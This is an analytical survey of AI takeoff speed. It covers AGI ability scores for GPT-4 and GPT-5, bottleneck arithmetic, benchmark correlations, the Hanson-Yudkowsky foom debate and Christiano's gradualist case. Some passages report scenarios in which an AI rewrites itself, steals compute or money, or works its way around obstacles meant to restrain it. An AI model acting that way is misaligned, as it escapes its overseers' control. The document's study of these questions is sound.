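Current AI systems offer a partial test, because researchers can measure their abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from the psychology of human intelligence. For over a century, psychologists have given people many tests and grouped the tests on which the same people tend to do well. This work led to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities and each of these into narrower ones.

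Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests for AI systems and defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored ten broad abilities out of 10 points each, for a maximum of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
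| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A low score doesn't imply high recalcitrance. GPT-4 scored 0 on both reasoning and auditory processing, while GPT-5 scored 7 and 6. Scores on three abilities (storage, retrieval and speed) did not change. The speed score hides the fact that both models already read, write and calculate quickly. They lose points mainly on tasks that involve images, sounds or a mouse pointer.

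Long-term storage is the ability to learn from recent experience and retain it, such as recalling a conversation from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues consider its absence perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because a system without it has to relearn the context of its work in every interaction. Their project website still lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the zero describes AI in 2025, and newer systems may do better.

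### Adding the scores or taking the weakest

The total adds up the ten scores, so it treats the abilities as perfect substitutes. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power, which treats the abilities as complements. They warn that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

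Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that adding up scores lets excellence in one ability make up for the absence of another. Fourati proposed a family of averages with the same form as an equally weighted CES function. The family runs from the ordinary average (ρ = 1) through the geometric mean (ρ = 0) to the harmonic mean (ρ = −1), which corresponds to Amdahl's law. GPT-5 scores 58%, 16% and 0% on these three averages. (The first figure is one point higher than the published total.) Averaged over ρ from −1 to 1, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

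Almost all of the fall comes from the zero for memory storage, and the 16% is partly an artefact. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaced the zero with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on the number chosen. The next table shows the averages recalculated from GPT-5's published scores, with only the memory storage score changed.

| Average | ρ | Storage at 0% | Storage at 1% | Storage at 30% |
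|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric | 0 | 0% | 39% | 54% |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0% | 9% | 49% |

Improving storage from 0% to 1%, which a user might never notice, raises the geometric mean from 0% to 39%. When storage is at 30%, the three averages are within 11 points of each other. The choice of average therefore matters much more when an ability is almost absent than when it is merely poor.

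Fourati defends the stricter averages partly by pointing out that poor working memory or slow mental processing can impair people's reasoning and learning. Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, of which two versions of the model solved about 10% and 18%. This second argument is weak because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ten abilities have no common scale, so they could easily be close by chance.

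The combination rule would matter less if developers could fix the weak abilities quickly. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the AGI definition, and Laura Hiscott sorted the missing abilities by the size of the advance each requires. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. On part of a spatial reasoning test, for example, OpenAI's models improved from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. On another test, which asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance, but Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary progress might be enough there too.

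Long-term storage was the only gap that Khoja and Hiscott thought would take a breakthrough to close. They meant one on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and they doubted that the field would need a completely new approach. Khoja gave a 50% chance of a company releasing a model with a total above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a note to a later cross-posting of his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. If he is right, even the ability that improved least between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would hold back the rest for only a few years. That delay is too long for a takeoff of minutes to days, but short enough for a moderate one in Bostrom's sense.

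### Other profiles and their weak points

More recent tests also show uneven abilities, but which weaknesses appear depends on what the tests include. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) adapted parts of the WAIS-IV, a standard intelligence test for adults, to test a range of AI models. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile of people in verbal comprehension and working memory, and below the 1st percentile in perceptual reasoning.

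Working memory is therefore a great strength on one test, while GPT-5 earns only 4 points out of 10 for it on the other. The tests define working memory differently, which explains at least part of the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues allot only 2 of the 10 points to memory for text, and GPT-5 earns both. The other 8 are for memory for sounds, images and combinations of the two. The missing points might hardly affect a system that does its research in text and code. To tell whether a low score is a bottleneck, one has to know which part of the ability is missing and whether the work requires it.

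*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several AI systems. The systems differ in overall level, but their abilities rank in largely the same order. Language and factual memory are among the strongest, while the weakest include planning, instrumental reasoning (working out how to achieve a goal) and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight). Poor planning seems much more likely to hamper AI research than poor object permanence. The paper combines the abilities using a smoothed version of the minimum, which gives the weakest one the most influence. Because this influence is assumed in the estimates, they are not evidence that it exists.

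*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also classifies systems by their weakest faculty. It describes ten faculties and separates systems that fall below the human median on at least one from systems that exceed it on all ten. A system could cross that line by improving a single faculty slightly, and its usefulness as a researcher might barely change.

One advantage of taking such lists from human psychology is that a company cannot narrow them to the abilities its own system is best at. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists settled on the ten-part structure before the dispute about AGI began. But adapting the tests to machines and weighting each ability came later, and evidence that the theory describes people well does not justify how either was done. Even in people, that evidence shows which abilities tend to occur together, not how much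 useful work a given combination produces.

### One general dimension in benchmark scores

AI models' scores on very different tests tend to rise together. These scores would correlate only weakly if abilities were entirely separate factors, each with its own recalcitrance. The research organization Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into a single index. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this index predicts the individual scores very well. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, slightly below the 0.79 for those from the same category.

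Researchers often measure this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that this combination accounted for 79.4% of the variation in a recent set of leading models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. Psychologists usually find 40–60% in people, so AI models are less specialized than people by this measure.

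These data do show a second dimension, which Epoch AI nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that a model high on this dimension is good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics. Abilities can therefore diverge, perhaps because companies choose to concentrate on different ones. If so, the divergence comes from effort rather than recalcitrance, and a company could reverse it by choosing differently.

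Performance on physical and spatial tests depends less on a single common dimension. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found that the first component accounted for 55.2% of the variation across 12 such benchmarks. General capability, measured with unrelated tests, explained roughly half of the agreement between the benchmarks. Among models of equal general capability, those that did better at spatial reasoning about videos tended to do worse at comparing several images. General progress may therefore improve a system's understanding of physical space less than its command of text.

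Some of the larger figures probably overstate the common dimension. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so comparing old and new models produces high correlations even between unrelated abilities. Principal component analysis may add to the effect. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), it treats all variation in the scores, including measurement error, as shared between tests. Small samples also make individual correlations unreliable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, but some of its correlations are based on as few as five models.

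### Why correlated scores do not make a missing ability harmless

The correlations are evidence against a bottleneck in which one weak ability stays at today's level while the others advance. If each new generation of models improves on nearly every test, the weak ability will probably improve too. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to improve even models' poor grasp of the physical world.

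However, scores can rise together at very different rates. Suppose three generations of a model score 20, 50 and 80 on coding and 1, 2 and 3 on memory. The two abilities are perfectly correlated, so a single dimension accounts for all the variation. If research required both abilities in equal amounts, the three generations could still use only 1, 2 and 3 points of their coding ability.

An ability that every model lacks doesn't affect the correlations between tests, because every model gets the same score on it. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored 0 for long-term storage. Developers also have little reason to use a test on which all models score 0, since it doesn't help them tell which of two models is better. The tests that people do use can therefore show a strong general dimension even if models completely lack some other ability.

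The correlations also don't show what would happen if a single ability failed. Newer models have usually had more computing power and training data, which improve many abilities at once. Cars with better engines also tend to have better brakes, but a car with a good engine still needs brakes. To find out whether one ability depends on another, researchers have to change one and see what happens to the other.

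Khoja and Hiscott describe two rough experiments of this kind. The first used Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they were given a written description of each puzzle instead of an image. In the second, an engineer enlarged puzzles from the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark without changing their logic, and the models did much worse. Both results suggest that poor perception was holding back the models' reasoning. So one weak ability can limit another, but the first experiment also shows a way round the weakness, because a written description makes up for most or all of it.

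Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a false impression of generality. In their main example, a model holds a large amount of text, such as an entire codebase, in its working memory to partly make up for its inability to store anything permanently. They consider this inefficient and computationally demanding, and they expect it to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Search tools can retrieve facts from documents, but the researchers don't think this replaces learning from experience.

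The workaround takes more computing power as projects grow longer. If a system starts each working session by rereading the records of all earlier sessions, it reads 45 records over ten sessions and 4,950 over a hundred, so a project ten times as long requires 110 times as much reading. Summaries would reduce the reading but might leave out a detail that later turns out to matter. A system with this weakness could keep working on its successor as long as it had enough computing power, but on long projects the rereading would take up more and more of the chips it needed for experiments.

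## Whether intelligence rests on a few insights or many parts

The tests in the previous section divide intelligence into about ten abilities, but there are other ways to divide it. A mind might depend mostly on one general method of learning, in which case a single discovery could improve nearly everything it does. Or it might depend on millions of separate facts and skills. Somebody would then have to improve each skill, and no single improvement would matter much.

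Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether intelligence rests on a few insights or many parts in blog posts in 2008 and a live debate in 2011, both collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed most about how likely a single AI program is to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

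Hanson expected fast growth, forecasting an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. But he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world combined, so his arguments are less directly relevant to the speed of takeoff than they may seem.

### Hanson's case for many small gains

Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture, the overall design that determines how it learns, from its content, the knowledge, routines and strategies it has built up. His first premise was that most ability comes from content. He illustrated this with New York. A planner could lay out a city in the desert with better roads and pipes, but few people would move there, because New York's value comes from having so many people already there, doing so many specific things.

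He also thought that content accumulates in small pieces from many sources. His example was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools and then use those tools to build still better ones. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these inventions did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have made much difference. Effective tools also require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

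If both premises are right, an isolated project can produce only a small share of the improvements it needs. An AI that kept its discoveries to itself would have to learn faster than everyone else combined, and Hanson thought it very unlikely that one or two advances in architecture could give it such a lead. Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure to weak feedback, since a mouse speeds up some of an engineer's work but does not improve the engineer's brain.

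Around 1980, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules. Yudkowsky and Hanson both admired it, but its progress slowed and then stopped. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. By 2011, Cyc had not taken off either. Yudkowsky counted this as slight evidence against Hanson, who replied that Cyc might still have too little content, or content in the wrong form. The two programs suggest that architecture and content are complements, since Eurisko stalled without much knowledge and Cyc did not learn fast despite having a great deal of it.

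Suppose that a mind has 1,000 equally valuable skills. If their values add up, doubling one skill raises the total by 0.1%. If the skills combine as in Amdahl's law, the gain is 0.05%, and if they are needed in fixed proportions, it is zero. Under all three rules, doubling one skill has little or no effect, but doubling all 1,000 in a week would double the total in a week. Having many skills therefore makes growth gradual only if progress in one brings little progress in the others.

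### The evidence from citations

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson later proposed using citations to measure how "lumpy" a field's progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Larger advances should attract more citations, so a field with unusually lumpy progress should have unusually unequal citations. However, when researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions for most fields lie on nearly the same curve. Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit this curve too, which would suggest that its progress is no lumpier than that of other fields. He presented this as a testable prediction and did not report citation data for machine learning.

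The argument depends on citations reflecting the size of an advance. Hanson acknowledged that they might instead reflect its rank within the field, though he thought this unlikely. If they did, the best paper of the year would get about the same share of citations whether it was twice or a thousand times as important as a typical paper.

Even if the measure works, ordinary fields have a few papers with far more citations than the rest, and a sudden takeoff might need only one exceptional advance. Small advances can also have a large effect together. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. None of the earlier improvements produced an explosion by itself, but together they produced one equivalent to 22,000 tons of TNT. The jump would not show up in citations spread over all those improvements.

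### Yudkowsky's case for a few insights

In the live debate, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers needed about ten more major insights, each comparable to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He was confident the number was more than one and less than a thousand, though he admitted this was partly intuition. He also argued that the brain's design cannot be very complicated, because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of data. He took at least 90% of it to be junk, and the rest has to specify the whole body, not just the brain.

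A short genome is evidence for a compact learning method, but it does not limit how much an adult has to learn, so it does not count against Hanson's claim about content. A compact method may also be very hard to find.

Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would together make it about a million times (2²⁰) as effective. He thought even this was nowhere near enough for a small project to overtake the world. His calculation makes two assumptions that favor Yudkowsky, that the gains multiply and that none of them depends on something else improving first.

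Yudkowsky also noted that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, though he called this weak evidence. Hanson replied that this could happen without a shared architecture, either because brain chemistry affects every task or because people choose partners of similar ability. But if brain chemistry does affect every task, it is a common factor, and improving it would raise many abilities at once.

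Speed is another common factor. Yudkowsky pointed out that a computer that could think as people do but a million times faster would fit a year of thought into 31 seconds. Hanson answered that rival projects would have equally fast computers. He added that computers had been around for decades without greatly changing the rate of economic growth, because innovation depends more on having good ideas and trying them in the right places than on raw computation.

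### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much further improvement a system gains by using its greater intelligence to design better intelligence. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. For AI, k would be the number of further improvements each improvement leads to.

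If k is below 1, a first improvement leads to a limited total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) improvements. The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is above 1, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

- With k below 1, progress fizzles out. This might happen if each equal gain in performance required many times more computing power than the last.
- With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
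- With k well above 1 and little delay between improvements, an AI rapidly surpasses everyone else.

The speed of growth depends as much on delay as on k. In the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons appeared late, when the products of earlier fissions broke down. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so the late neutrons limited how fast it could grow. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

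The same arithmetic applies to any chain of improvements with a slow part, though Yudkowsky did not claim that AI would behave like uranium. Suppose that quick software changes give an AI project a k of 0.99, and that new hardware, which takes a year to arrive, raises it to 1.01. Improvement would continue, but only at the pace of the hardware. If better software later raised the quick part above 1, the project would no longer have to wait for hardware. A slow factor can therefore set the pace even when it contributes only 2% of the gains, but a small improvement elsewhere can end that influence.

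Yudkowsky expected the quick gains to be large, because an AI could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing computers, without waiting for new factories. He thought that by the time these gains ran out, it might be able to design proteins that could build faster hardware. He also pointed out that uranium in a reactor can't respond to a control rod that absorbs its neutrons, whereas an intelligent system would look for a way around an obstacle. In effect, he assumed that factors can substitute for one another, or that a new route to improvement opens before the old one closes. He described a plausible sequence of such routes but gave no evidence that each would last long enough for the AI to reach the next.

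### What human evolution can show

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had been ten times harder than the last, and natural selection had favoured intelligence with constant strength, later gains would have taken far longer than earlier ones. But Yudkowsky argued that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He acknowledged that this short version of the argument was greatly oversimplified.

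The difference in brain size is also modest. Human brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. Yet humans have science and industry, and chimpanzees don't. Yudkowsky saw no sign of diminishing returns to better brain design, at least up to the human level.

These facts are good evidence against a barrier just above the level of apes, but much weaker evidence about what happens above the human level. The case for constant difficulty also depends on how strongly natural selection favoured intelligence. If that pressure rose sharply among our ancestors, improvements could have become much harder without taking longer. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because only a species that had become intelligent could ask how hard it was to get there.

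Evolution also changed several factors at once. Our ancestors gained larger brains, language, free hands and new ways of living together. If human tools are a thousand times better than a chimpanzee's, and a tripling of brain size had been entirely responsible, every doubling of brain size would have improved tools about 78-fold. More likely, several changes reinforced each other, as in Maxwell's multiplicative reading of brain evolution. Similarly, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his opinion that language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements in the brain rather than a clear change in its architecture.

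The evolutionary record therefore shows that every factor our ancestors needed could be improved, but not what would have happened if one of them had stayed the same. To learn that, we would need a lineage in which, say, the brain tripled in size but language never developed.

Living apes provide a rough comparison. Yudkowsky mentioned Kanzi, an ape who learned a surprising amount by watching researchers teach his mother but never became a scientist. Hanson replied that humans owe their success to culture, and that apes do not work for humans mainly because, like most animals, they will not take orders. When Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson said only that laboratories also have less demanding jobs. Apes' unwillingness to take orders does not explain why they do no science of their own.

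In the opposite case, people with brains much like ours had little accumulated knowledge for tens of thousands of years, and their technology improved very slowly. So brains and culture seem to be complements. This helps Yudkowsky's case in one respect, because people have already written down a great deal of their culture, and an AI that can learn from it would not have to rediscover it.

### Many parts in a fast takeoff

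In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described intelligence as a system of many interdependent subsystems. He compared them to organs, because a person without a heart dies rather than just becoming less efficient. He rejected the search for a single essence of intelligence and blamed that search for AI's earlier failures. In the 2011 debate, he still thought of the mind as several major systems that work together.

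This is close to the weakest-link picture, but Yudkowsky still expected a fast takeoff. One of his reasons was that engineers can plan ahead. Natural selection can build a complex organ only through steps that are useful at the time. If an eye required five genes, and each occurred independently in 20% of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. A new gene that works only alongside rare ones is therefore seldom useful, so natural selection has to establish the parts one by one. An engineer can design five new parts together and install them in a single upgrade.

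Yudkowsky's other reason was feedback. He expected an early AI to have primitive versions of all the necessary subsystems, already working as a whole, so it could help to improve each of them. If it found a better method for storing memories, for example, it could adopt that method and use it in all its later work. The human brain's way of storing memories, by contrast, has stayed much the same however much people have learned.

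In the growth model from the section on combining factors, having more parts slows takeoff if it adds to the total work. Suppose that n parts combine in fixed proportions and that the system divides its effort equally among them. If each part takes as much effort to improve as a mind with only one part, growth follows the same curve but takes n times as long. A one-week takeoff would become ten weeks with ten parts and about 19 years with a thousand. But dividing a mind into more parts need not add work. If each of the thousand parts takes only a thousandth of the effort, takeoff again lasts a week. It could be even shorter if one discovery improves many parts.

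A mind with more parts is more likely to have at least one that is very hard to improve. If each indispensable part independently has a 5% chance of being that hard, the chance that at least one is that hard is 40% with ten parts and over 99% with a hundred. So a bottleneck is much more likely in Hanson's picture than in Yudkowsky's, provided that the difficulties are independent and nothing can replace the hard part.

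Hanson himself described how a huge number of parts might arrive together through whole-brain emulation, a working computer model of a particular person's brain. An almost correct emulation would be useless, but a correct one would contain everything that person knows, without anyone having to program each piece separately. Hanson thought this could give one team a sudden advantage if computing power was already cheap when the first emulation worked, but he considered that combination relatively unlikely.

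### Two models of economic growth

The same disagreement appears in forecasts for the whole economy. In one model, human thinking is the main limit on growth, so the economy starts to double every few months or weeks once AI surpasses people at enough kinds of thinking. In the other, thinking is one of many limits, along with scientific instruments, factories, energy supplies and other tools that depend on each other, so AI could surpass people at every kind of thinking without pushing growth far above its present trend.

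The historical record cannot show what better brains would have done, because brains have hardly changed. As far as anyone can tell, people's brains today are no better than those of people 20,000 years ago, so tools, institutions and knowledge must account for most of the growth since then. This seems to support the model with many limits, but it is also consistent with large gains from better brains.

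World economic growth also slowed as computers improved, from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% a year in the 2010s, even though computers had long surpassed people at arithmetic. This is some evidence against the idea that superhuman thinking brings explosive growth. But by Amdahl's law, computers should have had little effect on growth while they did only a small part of the thinking. Slower population growth may also explain part of the decline.

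Physical limits are harder to dismiss. Many electric motors are already around 90% efficient, so even a superintelligent engineer could not double their efficiency. But an AI system can improve its software without a better motor, so physical limits on the whole economy may not limit AI research.

Hanson's own forecast of very fast growth, with many firms and inventors sharing in the progress, does not fit either model neatly.

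### Observations that would favour each side

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that a new program for the board game Go supported his side. AlphaGo Zero, from the AI company DeepMind, reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. It used one neural network instead of the two in its predecessor, and it discarded everything people had learned about Go.

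Hanson replied that one large advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how large advances usually are, just as one very large earthquake should hardly change estimates of earthquake size in general. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. Go is also unusually well suited to machine learning because its rules are exact, so a program can generate as many practice games as it needs and always find out who won. A system learning which drugs are safe cannot generate and score its own practice cases this way.

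Both sides can cite language models as evidence. The models learn a wide range of skills through one general training method, without anyone entering the knowledge by hand. But the method needs an enormous amount of text, which contains much of the content that Hanson considered essential. *Foom and Doom 1*, a later defence of a view close to Yudkowsky's, reports that most AI safety researchers consider his scenario somewhere between extremely unlikely and already disproved. Commenters there still disagree about whether intelligence has a simple core. One pointed out that each of the main mechanisms of modern neural networks takes a page or less to describe.

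The strong common dimension in benchmark scores doesn't show whether Yudkowsky or Hanson is right, because newer models differ from older ones in more than their training methods. Comparing old and new methods on the same data and computing power would be more informative. The results would support Yudkowsky's view if a few changes in method accounted for most of the progress and improved many unrelated abilities, and Hanson's if most of the progress came from thousands of adjustments, each useful for only one kind of task.

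Such a comparison would not settle how fast takeoff would be. Ten remaining insights could take a decade each, while many AI systems might make a million small improvements in a week. Yudkowsky therefore wanted each side to write down its assumed returns as a formal curve, which researchers could check against the history of brains, computers and economies.

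## Whether a lagging factor brings a jump or a gradual rise

Someone who believes in bottlenecks can still expect a fast takeoff. While one factor lags, improvements in the others bring little benefit but still accumulate, and the gains might all arrive together once somebody fixes the lagging factor. Similarly, a car factory that runs out of steering wheels can keep building the rest of each car. It sells nothing until the steering wheels arrive, but then it can finish hundreds of cars within days.

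### How unused gains build up

Suppose three factors stand at 100, 100 and 1, and they combine in fixed proportions. Output is then 1, and improving either of the first two adds nothing. Raising the third to 100 makes output 100 times larger. The table compares this with other ways of combining the factors, all with equal weights.

| Combination | ρ | Output at 100, 100 and 1 | Output at 100, 100 and 100 | Increase |
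|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 | 67 | 100 | 1.5-fold |
| Product | 0 | 21.5 | 100 | 4.6-fold |
| Stronger complements | −1 | 2.9 | 100 | 34-fold |
| Fixed proportions | −∞ | 1 | 100 | 100-fold |

The more a shortage holds output back, the more output rises when the shortage ends. With fixed proportions, this gain happens only once, because the other two factors limit output when the lagging factor is above 100. But if the system does its own research, it then puts 100 times as much effort into the next improvement.

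How suddenly output rises depends on how quickly the lagging factor improves. Output jumps if a single discovery raises the third factor from 1 to 100 overnight, but if that factor doubles every year, the same increase takes between six and seven doublings, so output grows steadily for nearly seven years.

Developers who controlled all three factors would work on the third rather than raise the other two to 100, since anything above 1 is wasted. Raising the first two that far makes sense only if they are useful for something else. For example, chip makers improved their products for games, phones and banks, and people write text for each other to read. Writers on takeoff call a store of unused gains an "overhang", and it is most plausible for inputs that people outside AI development produce for their own reasons.

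Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom's *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes a computing overhang of this kind. In its scenario, chips keep improving while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. When somebody finds them, there is enough cheap computing power to run a huge number of copies of the AI. The AI population could quickly exceed the human one, and its members might think thousands or millions of times faster than people. The longer the delay, the larger the overhang. If the price of computing power halves every 18 months, and the software arrives ten years after the hardware to run one copy became affordable, the same money will run about 100 copies.

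*Superintelligence 6* records a similar view from Bostrom, that recalcitrance could be very low if researchers find one last key insight when much else is ready. A system that lacked only this insight might go from well below human level to well above it, because its speed and memory would already exceed a person's. He also described a content overhang, in which a human-level system that reads very fast could quickly learn a great deal from the internet.

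Factors that can replace each other may cause a different kind of break. Bostrom noted that overall recalcitrance may drop abruptly when an easily improved approach overtakes a harder one. Suppose one type of AI has a capability of 10 and improves by 10% a year, while another starts at 1 and doubles every year. The first type stays ahead for almost four years. When the second overtakes it, the capability of the best AI does not jump, but its growth rate rises from 10% to 100% a year. People who follow only the best systems would have no warning, whereas anyone who measured the weaker type could have predicted when it would take the lead.

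### Whether developers would leave the gains unused

Katja Grace, who ran the reading group behind *Superintelligence 6*, doubted that these overhangs would still exist when AI reached the human level. She asked why a human-level system that could read very fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching that level. Likewise, if hardware is cheap and can partly replace good software, she would expect a project to be using plenty of it already. The gains would be huge if AI appeared fully formed at the human level, but developers are more likely to reach that level by using every source of improvement they can find.

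One participant replied that weaker systems might be unable to use these resources, perhaps because a system below a certain level cannot read at all. The participant admitted that this does not explain why the ability to read would arrive so suddenly. Alternatively, a human-level AI might be able to earn or steal the money for more hardware. That would matter much more to a few people working in a basement than to a government project with an enormous budget.

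The history of language models mostly supports Grace on text. Companies trained the models on a large part of the public internet when the models were still far below the human level at most tasks. A more capable system will not be reading that text for the first time, though it may still get more out of it, as a student might on rereading a textbook after learning calculus.

A hardware overhang similarly requires chips that AI developers are not already using to full effect. Even a company with no idle chips could have an overhang, since it could move chips from serving customers to running automated researchers. The gain would be limited by how many chips the company had and by how much more useful they were in research.

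### Worse versions of the missing part

Grace's objection concerns resources that developers already have. Christiano extended the same reasoning to the missing part. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says he took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson, revisiting some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that people usually work out how to make a slightly worse version of something before they work out how to make the thing itself. He added that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world. In the example with factors at 100, 100 and 1, a crude method that raised the third factor to 2 would double output, and a somewhat better one that raised it to 5 would increase output even more, so developers would not wait for a discovery that takes it straight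 to 100. Output would still rise a hundredfold in total, but the rise would start earlier and take longer.

Christiano also applied this to self-improvement, arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He further argued that if a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train an AI that could only transform the world. That investor would have made enormous profits for six months.

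Guns developed in this way. Early ones were slower to fire and less accurate than crossbows, and many separate inventions improved them over several centuries. Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception. A technology can improve suddenly if it does not work until several parts are in place, or if so few people are working on it that one team can make several advances before anyone else catches up. Both reasons probably explain the sudden success of the first aeroplanes.

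Christiano put this forecast in testable form. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year, and to double over eight years before it first doubles in two. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows with some arithmetic that the result of this test depends on how fast AI grows as well as on how smoothly it grows. Suppose that AI and people are perfect substitutes, so that world output is the sum of what each produces. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI went from almost nothing to 100% of human output, so world output had already doubled once and the takeoff counts as slow.

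If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 12.5% to 125% of human output. Ignoring growth in human output, world output had risen by only about an eighth over the previous four years. The takeoff would therefore fail Christiano's test even though AI output grew smoothly and exponentially. The threshold for failing is close to threefold growth a year, and the same post gives roughly the same threshold if AI and human work are perfect complements.

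### Missing insights and crowded fields

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online. Yudkowsky agreed that one can always find precursors if one looks hard enough, but denied that they must have nearly the same effect as what follows them. He argued that an AI built on 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's intelligence, just as no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas had a tenth of Amazon's market value.

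He sketched an example that combines Bostrom's missing insight and hardware overhang. In it, chimpanzees already have nearly everything humans have, including perception, concepts, and memory for events and skills. Adding some capacity for reflection produces a human. If AI researchers made a similar addition to software, they could then run it on 100 times as many chips and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast.

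In his original essay, Christiano answered the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution never selected them for being useful, so their near-uselessness is weak evidence of what developers would get by trying to build something useful. If general ability is so valuable, he argued, developers will accept higher costs or lower speed to get it early, when the system is still weak in other ways. Yudkowsky found this plausible but thought it did not show that years would pass between the first weakly general system and a dangerous one, since a company excited by the first might immediately give it 100 times as much computing power.

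Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how often such insights arrive. Yudkowsky compared the last step to a system that only starts working once it gets a technique such as batch normalization, which makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano expected this to happen all the time in individual projects but not at the frontier, where developers have already taken the easy gains. He attributed the sudden success of DeepMind's Go programs to a move from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and estimated that the jump equaled a few years of ordinary progress.

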